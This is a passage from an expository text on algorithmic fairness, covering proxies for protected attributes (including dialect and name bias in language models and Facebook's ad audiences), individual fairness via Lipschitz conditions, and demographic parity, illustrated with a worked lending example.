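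A language model can introduce a proxy that the original record lacked. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-matching profiles, each paired with 40 names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, so that "Beraterin", a female consultant, became "Berater". A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still reliably tell résumés written for male names from those written for female names. The qualifications were the same, so the difference came from the models' choice among formally neutral words. Résumés written for German and Turkish names were much harder to tell apart.

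### From available information to different decisions

An available proxy does not always change a decision. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the same résumés for suitability, any effect of ethnic background shared across the models was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The test had little power to find small effects, because most of the models shortlisted every applicant. A larger apparent effect in the same study was an artefact of the models' strong tendency to pick whichever résumé came first. When the models had to choose between two résumés and could not declare a tie, minority applicants appeared to win only 0.39 times as often as Anglo applicants. Once ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

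Facebook's advertising system, a large commercial product, gives clearer evidence of a proxy. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. After a lawsuit over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed in 2019 to offer a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and employment advertising. The new tool did not use age, sex, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code or the "interested in" field. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools by uploading lists of voters whose sex and age they knew from public records, then running the same advertisement to each tool's audiences.

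From a list of 10,000 men, the original tool produced an audience in which over 99% of the people who saw the advertisement were men, compared with over 95% for the blind tool. From a list of women, the blind tool produced an audience that was 91.2% female. From a list of 18-to-24-year-olds, both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22. The tools were designed to find people similar to those on the list. When a list contained only men, being male was part of the similarity, and online behaviour provided the information about gender that the blind tool lacked.

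The researchers also acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff. They built one list from Facebook employees' email addresses and another from random American phone numbers. The blind tool's audience for a job advertisement was 88% male when it used the employee list and 54% male when it used the random list. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second.

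The measurements cover people who saw the advertisement, so they also reflect Facebook's separate system for choosing whom to show it to within an audience, which can add its own skew. With one fixed audience, an advertisement for supermarket jobs reached 72% women, while one for jobs in artificial intelligence reached 66% men. Such skew cannot easily explain the employee result, since the advertisement, budget and account were the same for both lists. The evidence on race is weaker because the researchers did not know the race of most people in the audience. From a list of Black voters, the blind tool built an audience that contained 62.3% of a larger sample of Black voters and 12.3% of a similar white sample. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest that complex systems can reconstruct omitted features from many correlated ones, and they do not accuse Facebook of breaching the settlement.

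### Names and dialect in language models

Dialect can act as a proxy for race in language models even when a text never mentions race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a sociolinguistic method in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They gave 12 versions of older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard American English, and compared the models' predictions about the writers. One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations that kept the same meaning.

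The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious occupations. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialect or non-standard writing could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

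Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model's answers, did little to reduce the bias against the dialect. When the models were asked directly about African Americans, the average favourability of the adjectives they gave, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had such training. The average for adjectives linked to the dialect stayed near −1.1 and −1.0, so a developer who tested only direct questions would have seen a large improvement and missed the remaining bias.

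Tests of newer models show a similar split between names and dialect. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 models released later significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. The later models therefore don't show the old bias against Black names on this test, but the nine that favour Black names are still not group-blind.

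In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested both cues on the same 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a person in a short text.

| Question about the person | Black name compared with White name | African American English compared with standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
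| Self-disciplined | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable on average, and all 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to see, since anyone can test for it by swapping names. The pattern fits this explanation, but the study did not examine how developers trained the models.

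Dialect could be relevant to some jobs, because an employer may want formal standard English in letters to clients. That might explain part of the largest gap Törnberg found, a drop of 77.4 points in how often models called the writing professional. But it is a poor defence of the other judgements, since 16 of the 19 models also rated the writers as less intelligent, although the matched texts expressed the same content.

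Other recent tests have also found the dialect effect in different settings. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models on housing scenarios. Nine showed more negative associations with African American English when the person was a prospective neighbour, and all ten did when the person was a prospective roommate. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found bias both when models compared texts directly and when they judged them one at a time. Telling the model which dialect it was reading made the bias stronger.

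Testing a model with a single cue can't show whether it is blind to a group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the effects of different cues for the same group overlapped only partly. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues studied nearly a million résumé summaries by four models and found that names barely altered the facts reported but shifted the evaluative wording, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, so comparing average selection rates might miss the effect.

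### Defining the use of a proxy

If deleting A is too weak a requirement, one could extend the ban to proxies. This requires a definition that covers the neighbourhood example without forbidding every feature that differs between groups. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposes examining the intermediate steps of a program. Under its definition, a program uses a proxy if one of its steps produces a result that is strongly associated with the protected class and influences the final output. A result influences the output if changing it, with the other inputs held fixed, would change the output in at least one case. Their companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the same two conditions to private information.

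Under the strictest definition, a variable X is a perfect proxy for a protected class Z if each perfectly predicts the other, meaning there are functions f and g such that Pr(Z = f(X)) = Pr(g(Z) = X) = 1. In a city with two mostly white ZIP codes, w₁ and w₂, and two mostly Black ones, b₁ and b₂, a bank that lends only in w₁ and w₂ is using a proxy, because its test sorts people by race. A bank that lends only in w₁ and b₁, perhaps because both are suburbs, is not using a proxy. An applicant's ZIP code still reveals race, but knowing only whether it is one of the two where this bank lends does not.

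The definition also covers disguised sorting by race that a comparison of selection rates would miss. A bank could offer loans to people in the white ZIP codes and also to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. With the right mix, offers would show no association with race, but the bank would still have sorted applicants by race at an intermediate step, which an auditor could find in the code.

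Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use can satisfy a set of natural conditions if it considers only which function a program computes and ignores how the code computes it. An auditor therefore needs to look inside the model, whereas unawareness can be checked by submitting two test files. The search is also harder to interpret in a large neural network, where a step may combine thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning.

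Datta and colleagues leave it to human judgement, outside the formal definition, to decide which uses of a proxy are acceptable, because business necessity may excuse some of them. A lender must also decide how strongly a feature has to be associated with group membership to count as a proxy, since perfect proxies are rare. In the lending example, guessing an applicant's group from neighbourhood is right 90% of the time. Guessing it from the score band is right 70% of the time, because most High applicants belong to group 1 and most Low applicants to group 2. With a low enough threshold, the score band would count as a proxy along with neighbourhood.

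### Deleting correlated features

A simpler repair is to delete features that correlate with A. In the lending example, deleting neighbourhood doesn't reduce accuracy, because it has no bearing on repayment. If the score band were deleted as well, the lender couldn't tell applicants apart. It would estimate everyone's chance of repaying at 50%, below the two-thirds cut-off, and refuse all 2,000. Datta and colleagues observe that with enough inputs we can expect to predict any protected class, so a ban on everything that predicts it would rule out most machine-learning models.

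Deleting only the most obvious proxies may achieve little. Facebook's modified tool ignored ZIP code, school and relationship status as well as sex and age, but its audiences remained almost as skewed. An X-ray has no separate variable to delete, and blurring the image enough to hide race could also hide signs of disease. An employer could remove the whole activities and interests section from résumés. But when Chen and Xiao had models choose between a résumé with that section and one without it, the models tended to pick the one with it, so an applicant whose section had been removed could lose to one who had kept it.

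### Representations scrubbed of the group

A more ambitious approach replaces the original features X with new ones, Z, designed to hide the group, A, while keeping information about the outcome. In one common method, one model produces Z and a second is trained to predict A from it. Training adjusts the first model until the second fails. Any later model built on Z should be unable to recover A. Engineers can use A to train the model that produces Z without supplying A when the lender makes a decision.

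The lending example shows how much this can destroy. Suppose the lender may compute Z only from the score band, and each value of Z must be equally common in both groups. Let a value apply to shares h, m and l of the High, Medium and Low applicants. Equal frequency requires

600h + 200m + 200l = 200h + 200m + 600l,

which implies h = l. The new features cannot distinguish High from Low at all. They can record only whether an applicant is in the Medium band, and half of the applicants would repay whether they are in it or not. A blind lender gains nothing from knowing Z.

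In other data, some useful features Z may have the same distribution in both groups overall. But *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no useful features remain if Z must also have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. This second requirement matters because differences in Z between the two groups' repayers can give repayers in one group lower scores than repayers in the other.

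The proof takes a few lines. Let Q₁ be the distribution of Z among people who would repay and Q₀ its distribution among those who would default, both the same in each group by the second requirement. If the base rates are p₁ and p₂, the overall distribution is p₁Q₁ + (1 − p₁)Q₀ in group 1 and p₂Q₁ + (1 − p₂)Q₀ in group 2. The first requirement makes these equal, so

(p₁ − p₂)(Q₁ − Q₀) = 0.

When the base rates differ, Q₁ must equal Q₀. Repayers and defaulters then look the same in Z, so no model built on Z, however powerful, can tell them apart. This is true for any method of constructing Z.

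Partial scrubbing can preserve some information, but it leaves gaps between groups, and Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how large those gaps must be. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in selection rates, let ρ be the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and measure predictive signal by the difference between the true and false positive rates within a group. The signal can be at most (ε + ρ) / |p₁ − p₂|. In the lending example, the base rates differ by 0.24. The one-cut-off rule has a signal of 0.458 in group 1, so any decision that keeps this much signal must have ε + ρ of at least 0.11. The rule's ε + ρ is 0.75, so the bound leaves room for smaller gaps, but it doesn't show how much of that reduction a lender could achieve with these applicants.

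Matsui Smola and Smola tested three established scrubbing methods on two income datasets and on data from COMPAS, the reoffending tool. No result exceeded the limit, and most fell well below it, so the methods lost more predictive signal than they had to. Leaving the scores alone and setting a separate, partly random cut-off for each group came much closer to the limit. Such a rule needs A at the moment of decision, which unawareness forbids.

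## Individual fairness: treating similar people similarly

Fairness through unawareness guarantees equal treatment only to applicants whose files match in every permitted feature. Few real applicants match that closely, and an optimised model can use the differences between them to infer their groups. Individual fairness extends the protection to similar people by requiring that the more similar two people are in ways that matter for a decision, the more similarly the decision-maker must treat them. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the idea its standard mathematical form.

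### A limit on differences in treatment

The definition starts from a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which measures how much they differ for the purposes of a particular task. It is 0 for people whom the decision-maker has no reason to distinguish, and close to 1 for people who have almost nothing relevant in common. The decision rule M is randomised, so it gives each person a probability of each outcome. It must satisfy

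D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y,

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. For a loan, D is simply the gap between two applicants' chances of approval. Applicants at distance 0.1 may have chances of 70% and 80%, but not 70% and 90%. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz condition. Differential privacy, a standard way of protecting people whose records are in a database, has the same form, because it requires similar databases to give similar answers.

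In the lending example, let the distance between two applicants be the difference in their chances of repaying. High and Medium applicants are then 0.3 apart, and High and Low applicants are 0.6 apart. The one-cut-off rule violates the condition because it gives High applicants an approval chance of 1 and Medium applicants a chance of 0. A lender could comply by approving each applicant with a probability equal to their chance of repaying. Without randomness, it could comply only by approving everyone or refusing everyone.

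| | One cut-off | Approval chance equal to repayment chance | Most profitable compliant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Low | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Selection rate, group 1 | 60% | 62% | 42% |
| Selection rate, group 2 | 20% | 38% | 18% |
| Gap between groups | 40 points | 24 points | 24 points |
| Expected profit | 320 | −68 | 132 |

The profit figures again assume that a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses two. Many rules satisfy the condition, and Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose the most useful one. This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the limits are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can solve it efficiently. If h, m and l are the approval chances in the three bands, the lender maximises

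320h − 200m − 1,120l,

where neighbouring bands may differ by at most 0.3. Each coefficient is the profit or loss from approving a whole band. The lender approves 30% of Medium applicants at a loss, because each point it adds to their chance lets it add a point to the chance of High applicants.

The condition costs this lender more than half its profit, and a lottery now denies loans to 320 of the 800 High applicants. Two identical applicants have the same chance, but one may get a loan and the other may not. Some sharp cut-offs also seem worth keeping. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites Johnson and Jordan's (2018) objection that a very similar formal principle would forbid a minimum driving age.

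Larger distances would remove these drawbacks. If every distance were multiplied by 10/3 and capped at 1, all three bands would be 1 apart and the one-cut-off rule would comply. Whoever sets the distance must therefore decide both which people are similar and how large a difference in treatment a given difference in repayment justifies.

The result also depends on whether the condition applies to scores or to decisions. Eva applies it to risk scores in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024). The lender's scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 pass that test because they differ by exactly the permitted amounts, but if the lender then applies a cut-off, one applicant can be certain of approval while another, whose score is 0.3 lower, is certain of refusal.

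### Why the distance may use the protected attribute

The "awareness" in the title of Dwork and colleagues' paper refers to the distance, which may take the protected attribute A into account. In the earlier variant of the lending example, Medium applicants repaid 30% of the time in group 1 and 70% in group 2. Under a distance based on true repayment chances, the two groups' Medium applicants are 0.4 apart, so the lender may treat them differently even though their permitted features are the same, which unawareness forbids. Group 2's Medium applicants are only 0.1 from High applicants under this distance, so the lender may not approve every High applicant and refuse every Medium applicant in group 2, as the group-blind lender did.

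Dwork and colleagues describe a similar case in recruitment. Suppose one culture steers its most talented students towards engineering and another towards finance. A recruiter who ignores culture and looks for a finance background will pick the less talented members of the first culture. A distance that takes culture into account can place the engineers from one culture close to the financiers from the other.

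The condition also limits the use of proxies, even when nobody has identified them. In the neighbourhood example, High applicants in the North and the South were equally likely to repay, so the distance between them is 0. A rule that approves one set and refuses the other violates individual fairness, whether or not neighbourhood is correlated with group membership. The protection would be weaker if the lender calculated the distance from the managers' biased decisions, because the two sets of applicants would then appear to be 0.36 apart.

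Other fairness criteria can define the distance between people. Counterfactual fairness, for example, amounts to setting a distance of 0 between a person and who they would have been in another group.

### When similar treatment produces similar selection rates

The condition limits how far the groups' selection rates can differ, even though it isn't defined in terms of groups. Matching each member of group 1 with a member of group 2, from the same band where possible, gives 600 pairs in the same band and 400 pairs of a High applicant from group 1 and a Low applicant from group 2. Applicants in a same-band pair must have equal chances of approval, while those in a High-Low pair may have chances that differ by up to 60 points. The gap in selection rates equals the average difference across all pairs, so under any compliant rule it is at most 40% of 60 points, or 24 points. Both compliant rules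 in the table reach this limit.

The earthmover distance between the groups is 0.24. If we picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the bands, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels. Here 40% of group 1 has to move from High to Low, a distance of 0.6, so the work is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

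Dwork and colleagues prove that this holds for any two groups. The gap in selection rates under a compliant rule is never larger than the earthmover distance, and if no two people are more than 1 apart, some compliant rule creates a gap equal to the earthmover distance. The second half of the proof uses the duality of linear programs. Finding the largest gap a compliant rule can create and finding the least work needed to move the earth are two forms of one problem, with the same answer.

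Individual fairness thus guarantees nearly equal selection rates exactly when the earthmover distance between the groups is small. When the earthmover distance is large, a lender can still equalise the rates, for example by holding a lottery, but the condition does not require this. Under the rescaled distance, which places any two of the three bands 1 apart, the earthmover distance is 0.4, and the condition permits the original 40-point gap.

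In the lending example, the largest permitted gap equals the gap in base rates, 62% against 38%. The two are always equal when distance is defined as the difference in repayment chance and one group has higher chances throughout the distribution. Under this definition, the gap in the lender's treatment of the groups can be at most as large as the difference between their repayment rates.

### Fair affirmative action

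When groups are far apart, equal selection rates (demographic parity) require preferential treatment. Imposing both parity and the full Lipschitz condition leaves the decision-maker very little choice. In the lending example, applicants in the same band are at distance 0 regardless of group, so the rule must treat them alike. If selection rates must also be equal, High and Low applicants must have the same chance of approval, for the same arithmetical reason that the scrubbed features were useless. Under that restriction, the lender does best by refusing everyone.

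Requiring individual fairness without parity has dangers too. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who wants to avoid a minority, most of whose members have low credit scores. The advertiser shows people with low scores a deliberately hostile advertisement, which drives away most of the minority and few of the majority even though similar people are treated alike.

"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes fair affirmative action, which requires equal selection rates and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. In the simplest version, the condition does not apply between groups at all. The lender's most profitable rule is then to approve High applicants in group 1 with probability 30%, High applicants in group 2 with probability 60%, and Medium applicants in group 2 with probability 30%, and to refuse everyone else. The selection rate is 18% in both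 groups, and the profit is 90 units. But a High applicant in group 2 is twice as likely to get a loan as a High applicant in group 1, although both are equally likely to repay.

Another weakness of this simple version is that the Lipschitz condition limits differences in treatment without requiring that better applicants be treated better. A lender who wanted to discredit group 2 could therefore favour its Low applicants over its High ones and later cite the defaults as evidence against the group.

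To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues prefer a version that still uses distances between groups. It matches each member of the disadvantaged group with a mixture of people from the advantaged group, keeping the total distance between matches as small as possible while ensuring that the mixtures together reproduce the advantaged group's make-up. It then finds the best rule for the advantaged group, counting the profits and losses from both groups, and gives each member of the disadvantaged group the average treatment of their matches. The original limits between groups still hold approximately. The largest amount by which each member of the disadvantaged group exceeds a limit, averaged over that group, is no larger than the average distance between matches.

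The matching can be expensive. In the lending example, it pairs group 1's 600 High applicants with all 200 High applicants in group 2, about 140 Medium ones and about 260 Low ones. Approving them all would lose about 114 units, and approving the matches for the other bands would lose even more, so the lender again refuses everyone. Dwork and colleagues mention an option in which the lender has no say in decisions about the disadvantaged group. The lender would then approve 42% of each group and lose money overall.

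They also suggest changing the distance so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. This reflects the view that ordinary measures miss potential that people have lacked the resources to develop. The Lipschitz condition would then imply parity without exceptions, but only because whoever chose the distance had already settled the dispute about affirmative action.

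### Who sets the distance

Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Ideally it would express the truth about who is similar, or failing that, the best approximation on which society could agree. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) interprets this as a process of social revision in the style of the philosopher John Rawls. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that similarity is "an essentially contested construct". People who disagree about what makes two applicants alike have different ideas of what similarity is, not just different estimates of it, so there may be no single truth for society to approximate.

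A lender could try to avoid the dispute by using data to find the features that best predict repayment, then counting people as similar when they share those features. Eva objects that this uses one predictive algorithm to judge the fairness of another. If the first algorithm must also be individually fair, it needs its own distance, and so on without end. If it need not be fair, there is little reason to trust its results. Several models may also be equally accurate while relying on different features, and each would give a different distance.

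Eva's own proposal, base rate tracking, compares groups rather than individuals. It requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The lender's average scores of 0.62 and 0.38 satisfy it. Nobody has to decide how similar two individuals are, but the criterion allows wide differences in treatment within a group. It also relies on the recorded base rates, which may be wrong.

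Fleisher argues that any choice of distance depends on earlier moral judgements. He compares two universities that both use race to assess applicants. One prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and they have had less access to preparation. Each university can construct a distance under which it treats similar people similarly. Requiring similar treatment for similar people does not determine which distance is fair, so using individual fairness to define fairness would be circular.

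The lending example has the same dependence. A lender who uses the chance of repayment as the distance assumes that it does not matter whether a low chance comes from reckless spending or from an insecure job in a poor neighbourhood. Fleisher considers the reply that the distance is still useful as a record of moral judgements, which the Lipschitz condition then applies consistently. This reply seems right, and it fits the original proposal that the distance should be public. Critics can argue about a published distance more easily than about the weights inside a model. But accepting the reply means giving up the claim that the principle itself explains what fairness is.

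### Cases that pass the test and still seem unfair

Even with an agreed distance, a rule can satisfy the condition and still be unfair. Fleisher describes a college admissions system that rejects everyone, and a risk tool whose makers raise every defendant's score by the same amount for no reason. Both treat similar people similarly. Fleisher thinks a capable student whom the college rejected could properly call the decision unfair, which counts against the reply that these systems are unjust or harmful but not unfair. A definition that counted such systems as fair would also be less useful for making machine learning more ethical.

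Eva discusses a stronger version of the condition, which also requires people's treatment to differ at least as much as they do. In the lending example, High and Medium applicants would then need approval chances exactly 30 points apart, so refusing everyone or using a plain lottery would violate the condition. But approving High, Medium and Low applicants with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% would satisfy it, because it restricts only the size of the gaps, not which applicants get the higher chances.

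A fairness criterion that specifies who should be treated better requires a ranking by merit. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes such a criterion from Joseph and colleagues (2016), which forbids favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. Fleisher responds that oppression affects who acquires qualifications, so a rule based on merit may reproduce the bias it is meant to correct.

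Fleisher also doubts that a numerical distance always exists. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points. The committee agrees that this improves her application but still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, then Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire is both before and after the retest. But the retest brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of numerical distances can match all three of the committee's judgments.

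Fleisher suggests that a partial ranking might replace the distance, although it would lose information about how large the differences are. A defender of the distance could also deny that indecision implies equal distance. In the Lipschitz condition, the distance only limits how differently the committee may treat two applicants. A committee that cannot weigh charity work against science prizes could still agree that neither applicant's chance should exceed the other's by more than ten percentage points.

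### Whether measured differences are real

The distance between two applicants also depends on whether their files describe them accurately. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the construct space, the qualities a decision-maker would like to use, from the observed space, the features it can measure. A college might care about perseverance but have only a score from a questionnaire. They define fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close in the construct space, but the algorithm has access only to the observed space.

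Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about how the construct space, which represents people's true characteristics, relates to the measured data. Under "what you see is what you get", the measured distances between people are almost the same as the true ones. Under "we're all equal", the groups are alike in the construct space, so any difference between them in the data comes from how society has shaped or measured the features. They show that an algorithm can guarantee individual fairness only under the first assumption. If two equally reliable borrowers look different on paper because one of them borrowed informally, a rule based on the measured distances may give them very different chances of getting a loan.

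These assumptions are hard to test, because nobody can observe the construct space directly. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, recorded reoffending will differ between groups even when actual reoffending does not. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether actual reoffending differs.

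Neither assumption has to be true. The measured gap between two groups may be partly real and partly measurement error, and Binns notes that the true gap could even run in the opposite direction. An accurately measured difference can also be unjust, and the lender must still decide whether to hold it against applicants.

### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Binns uses these assumptions to argue that the conflict between individual and group fairness is only apparent. He considers a bank whose records show women repaying less often than men. If the bank concludes that its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, it can either equalise selection rates or adjust the distance so that a woman with some late payments counts as similar to a man with fewer. Either way, some men will complain that they lost a loan to a less qualified woman. If the bank instead attributes the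 difference to personal choices, it can leave the distance unadjusted or use a group criterion that accepts different base rates.

| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted distance | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

Binns argues that the real conflict is between the two rows. A man who complains when the bank uses an adjusted distance is disputing its view of the cause, and he could make the same complaint about demographic parity. Criteria of the same kind can also conflict, as equal calibration and equal error rates do.

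Binns denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals, which is a reason one might still give for preferring it. An individually fair model, like any statistical model, generalises from a group, though the group is more finely defined. Full justice to the individual would mean looking at each case afresh, including facts that the model does not record. Binns suggests that anyone who demands this should reconsider using machine learning for the decision at all.

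*The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, a later article by Friedler and her co-authors, argues instead that individual and group notions of fairness reflect fundamentally different goals. Both sides agree, though, that the choice of criterion depends on assumptions about the world. Binns is right that someone with a single, settled view of the cause of the gap has little reason to impose an unadjusted distance together with equal selection rates. But the cause is often mixed or disputed, and then the bank must still decide whose complaint to accept. An adjusted distance is more flexible than strict parity in such cases, because a lender who attributed half of the 24-point gap to unfair records could adjust the distance to allow a gap of 12 points.

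### Learning the distance from people's judgements

Most research on obtaining a distance has turned to human judgement, on the theory that people can recognise similar cases even if they cannot state a rule. The number of comparisons is an obvious obstacle. The 2,000 applicants in the lending example form almost two million pairs. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a fair-minded arbiter how far each person is from one or a few representative people, and then extending the results to people the arbiter has not seen. With one representative r, this takes 1,999 comparisons. If the arbiter's answers obey the ordinary rules of distance, then

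d(x, y) ≥ |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|,

so the difference between two answers never exaggerates how far apart two people are. A lender who uses these differences as limits may treat people more alike than necessary, but will not exceed the arbiter's own limits.

Arbiters may also find it hard to express similarity as a number. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) therefore starts from simpler judgements about which pairs of people deserve similar treatment. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues collected people's judgements on cases from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and tried to infer the measure of similarity behind them. Their approach assumes that the judgements reflect people's actual standard of fairness.

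Fleisher thinks implicit bias makes this assumption risky. Averaging the answers of many arbiters removes random errors but not errors they share. If arbiters tend to place group 2's High applicants 0.2 away from group 1's, when the true distance is 0, a larger panel will only estimate the 0.2 more precisely. The lender could then give group 2's High applicants a chance 20 percentage points lower and still pass the test. Fleisher recommends also checking group statistics, since a bias that is invisible in any one comparison may show up in the totals. He adds that moral philosophers also rely on fallible intuitions, and test them against principles and theories.

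In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (2025), Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues use learning theory to examine what makes a fairness criterion individual. They argue that fairness criteria should rest on comparisons, and that any failure of individual fairness should show up in finite evidence. Under the one-cut-off rule, a single pair of applicants provides such evidence, because the High applicant is certain to be approved and the Medium applicant is certain to be refused. But the pair is evidence of unfairness only if one accepts that the two applicants are just 0.3 apart.

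## Demographic parity: equal selection rates

Individual fairness compares pairs of people, whereas demographic parity, the simplest outcome-based criterion, compares group totals. It requires every group to have the same selection rate:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = a′) for every pair of groups a and a′.

Many authors call it statistical parity. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) also describes a version for scores, called independence, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group. The lender's scores fail this test before anyone makes a decision, because 60% of group 1 but only 20% of group 2 are in the High band.

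### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

Selection rates in real data almost never match exactly, so an auditor needs a measure of the gap, such as the difference between the two rates. Dwork and colleagues define parity "up to bias ε", which for a yes-or-no decision means that the rates differ by at most ε. Under the one-cut-off rule, the difference is 60% − 20%, or 40 percentage points.

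Another measure is the ratio of the lower rate to the higher, here 20 / 60 = 0.33. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from United States employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If group 1's rate stayed at 60%, group 2's would have to reach 48% to pass. If the lender kept to 800 loans, it could pass by making 444 in group 1 and 356 in group 2. Each of the 156 loans moved to group 2 would lower expected repayments by 0.3, reducing the total from 640 to about 593.

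The difference and the ratio can disagree. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point but have a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 90% and 72% differ by 18 points but have a ratio of 0.8, which passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is about 0.95, but the second group is refused at twice the rate of the first. Readers can't work out the selection rates from the ratio alone, so it helps to publish the rates too.

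### Parity among people with the same legitimate features

A weaker criterion, conditional statistical parity, compares only people who share some legitimate features L:

P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a′) for every l.

If L is the score band, the one-cut-off rule satisfies this criterion exactly. The 40-point gap in selection rates remains, but under this criterion the bands account for all of it.

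In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) call such a feature a "claim differentiator" because it marks which people have an equal moral claim to the benefit. Choosing L is therefore a moral decision, and a bad choice can hide discrimination. In the earlier neighbourhood example, a model trained on biased decisions approved applicants based on where they lived, accepting 90% of group 1's High applicants and 10% of group 2's. If an auditor counts neighbourhood as legitimate and compares people within the same band and neighbourhood, the measured gap is zero.

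### The case for equal rates

Demographic parity does not depend on repayment records. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when flawed or biased measurement makes the outcome label unreliable.

In the lending example, suppose the two groups are really identical, but the records understate group 2's reliability. All 200 of its recorded Medium applicants and 200 of its recorded Low applicants are as reliable as High applicants. Half of the other 400 recorded Low applicants are really Medium, and half are Low. Under the one-cut-off rule, the lender still makes 600 loans in group 1 and 200 in group 2, and borrowers repay 640. If the lender instead makes 400 loans in each group, choosing the applicants with the best recorded scores, everyone it approves is really a High applicant. Borrowers again repay 640, so parity doesn't reduce repayments here. The lender doesn't need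 to know whose records are wrong, so long as the records rank group 2's best 400 applicants above the rest.

The argument is different when the records are accurate and the difference they show results from injustice. If discrimination has left people in group 2 with less secure jobs, more of them will default. Parity then leads to more defaults for the lender and refusals for some applicants it would otherwise have approved, and defenders of parity have to argue that the lender and those applicants should bear these losses. They can say that a lender who relies on the difference in default rates passes the effects of past discrimination on to the next generation. An applicant in group 1 who is refused a loan because of parity can reply that they did nothing to cause the discrimination.

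Parity also limits the harm from proxies. Under the one-cut-off rule, group 1 makes up 75% of approved applicants but 33% of refused applicants. When selection rates are equal, it makes up 50% of both, so no one can learn anything about a person's group from the decision alone. Dwork and colleagues consider this a merit of parity because it holds whatever redundant information the model has used.

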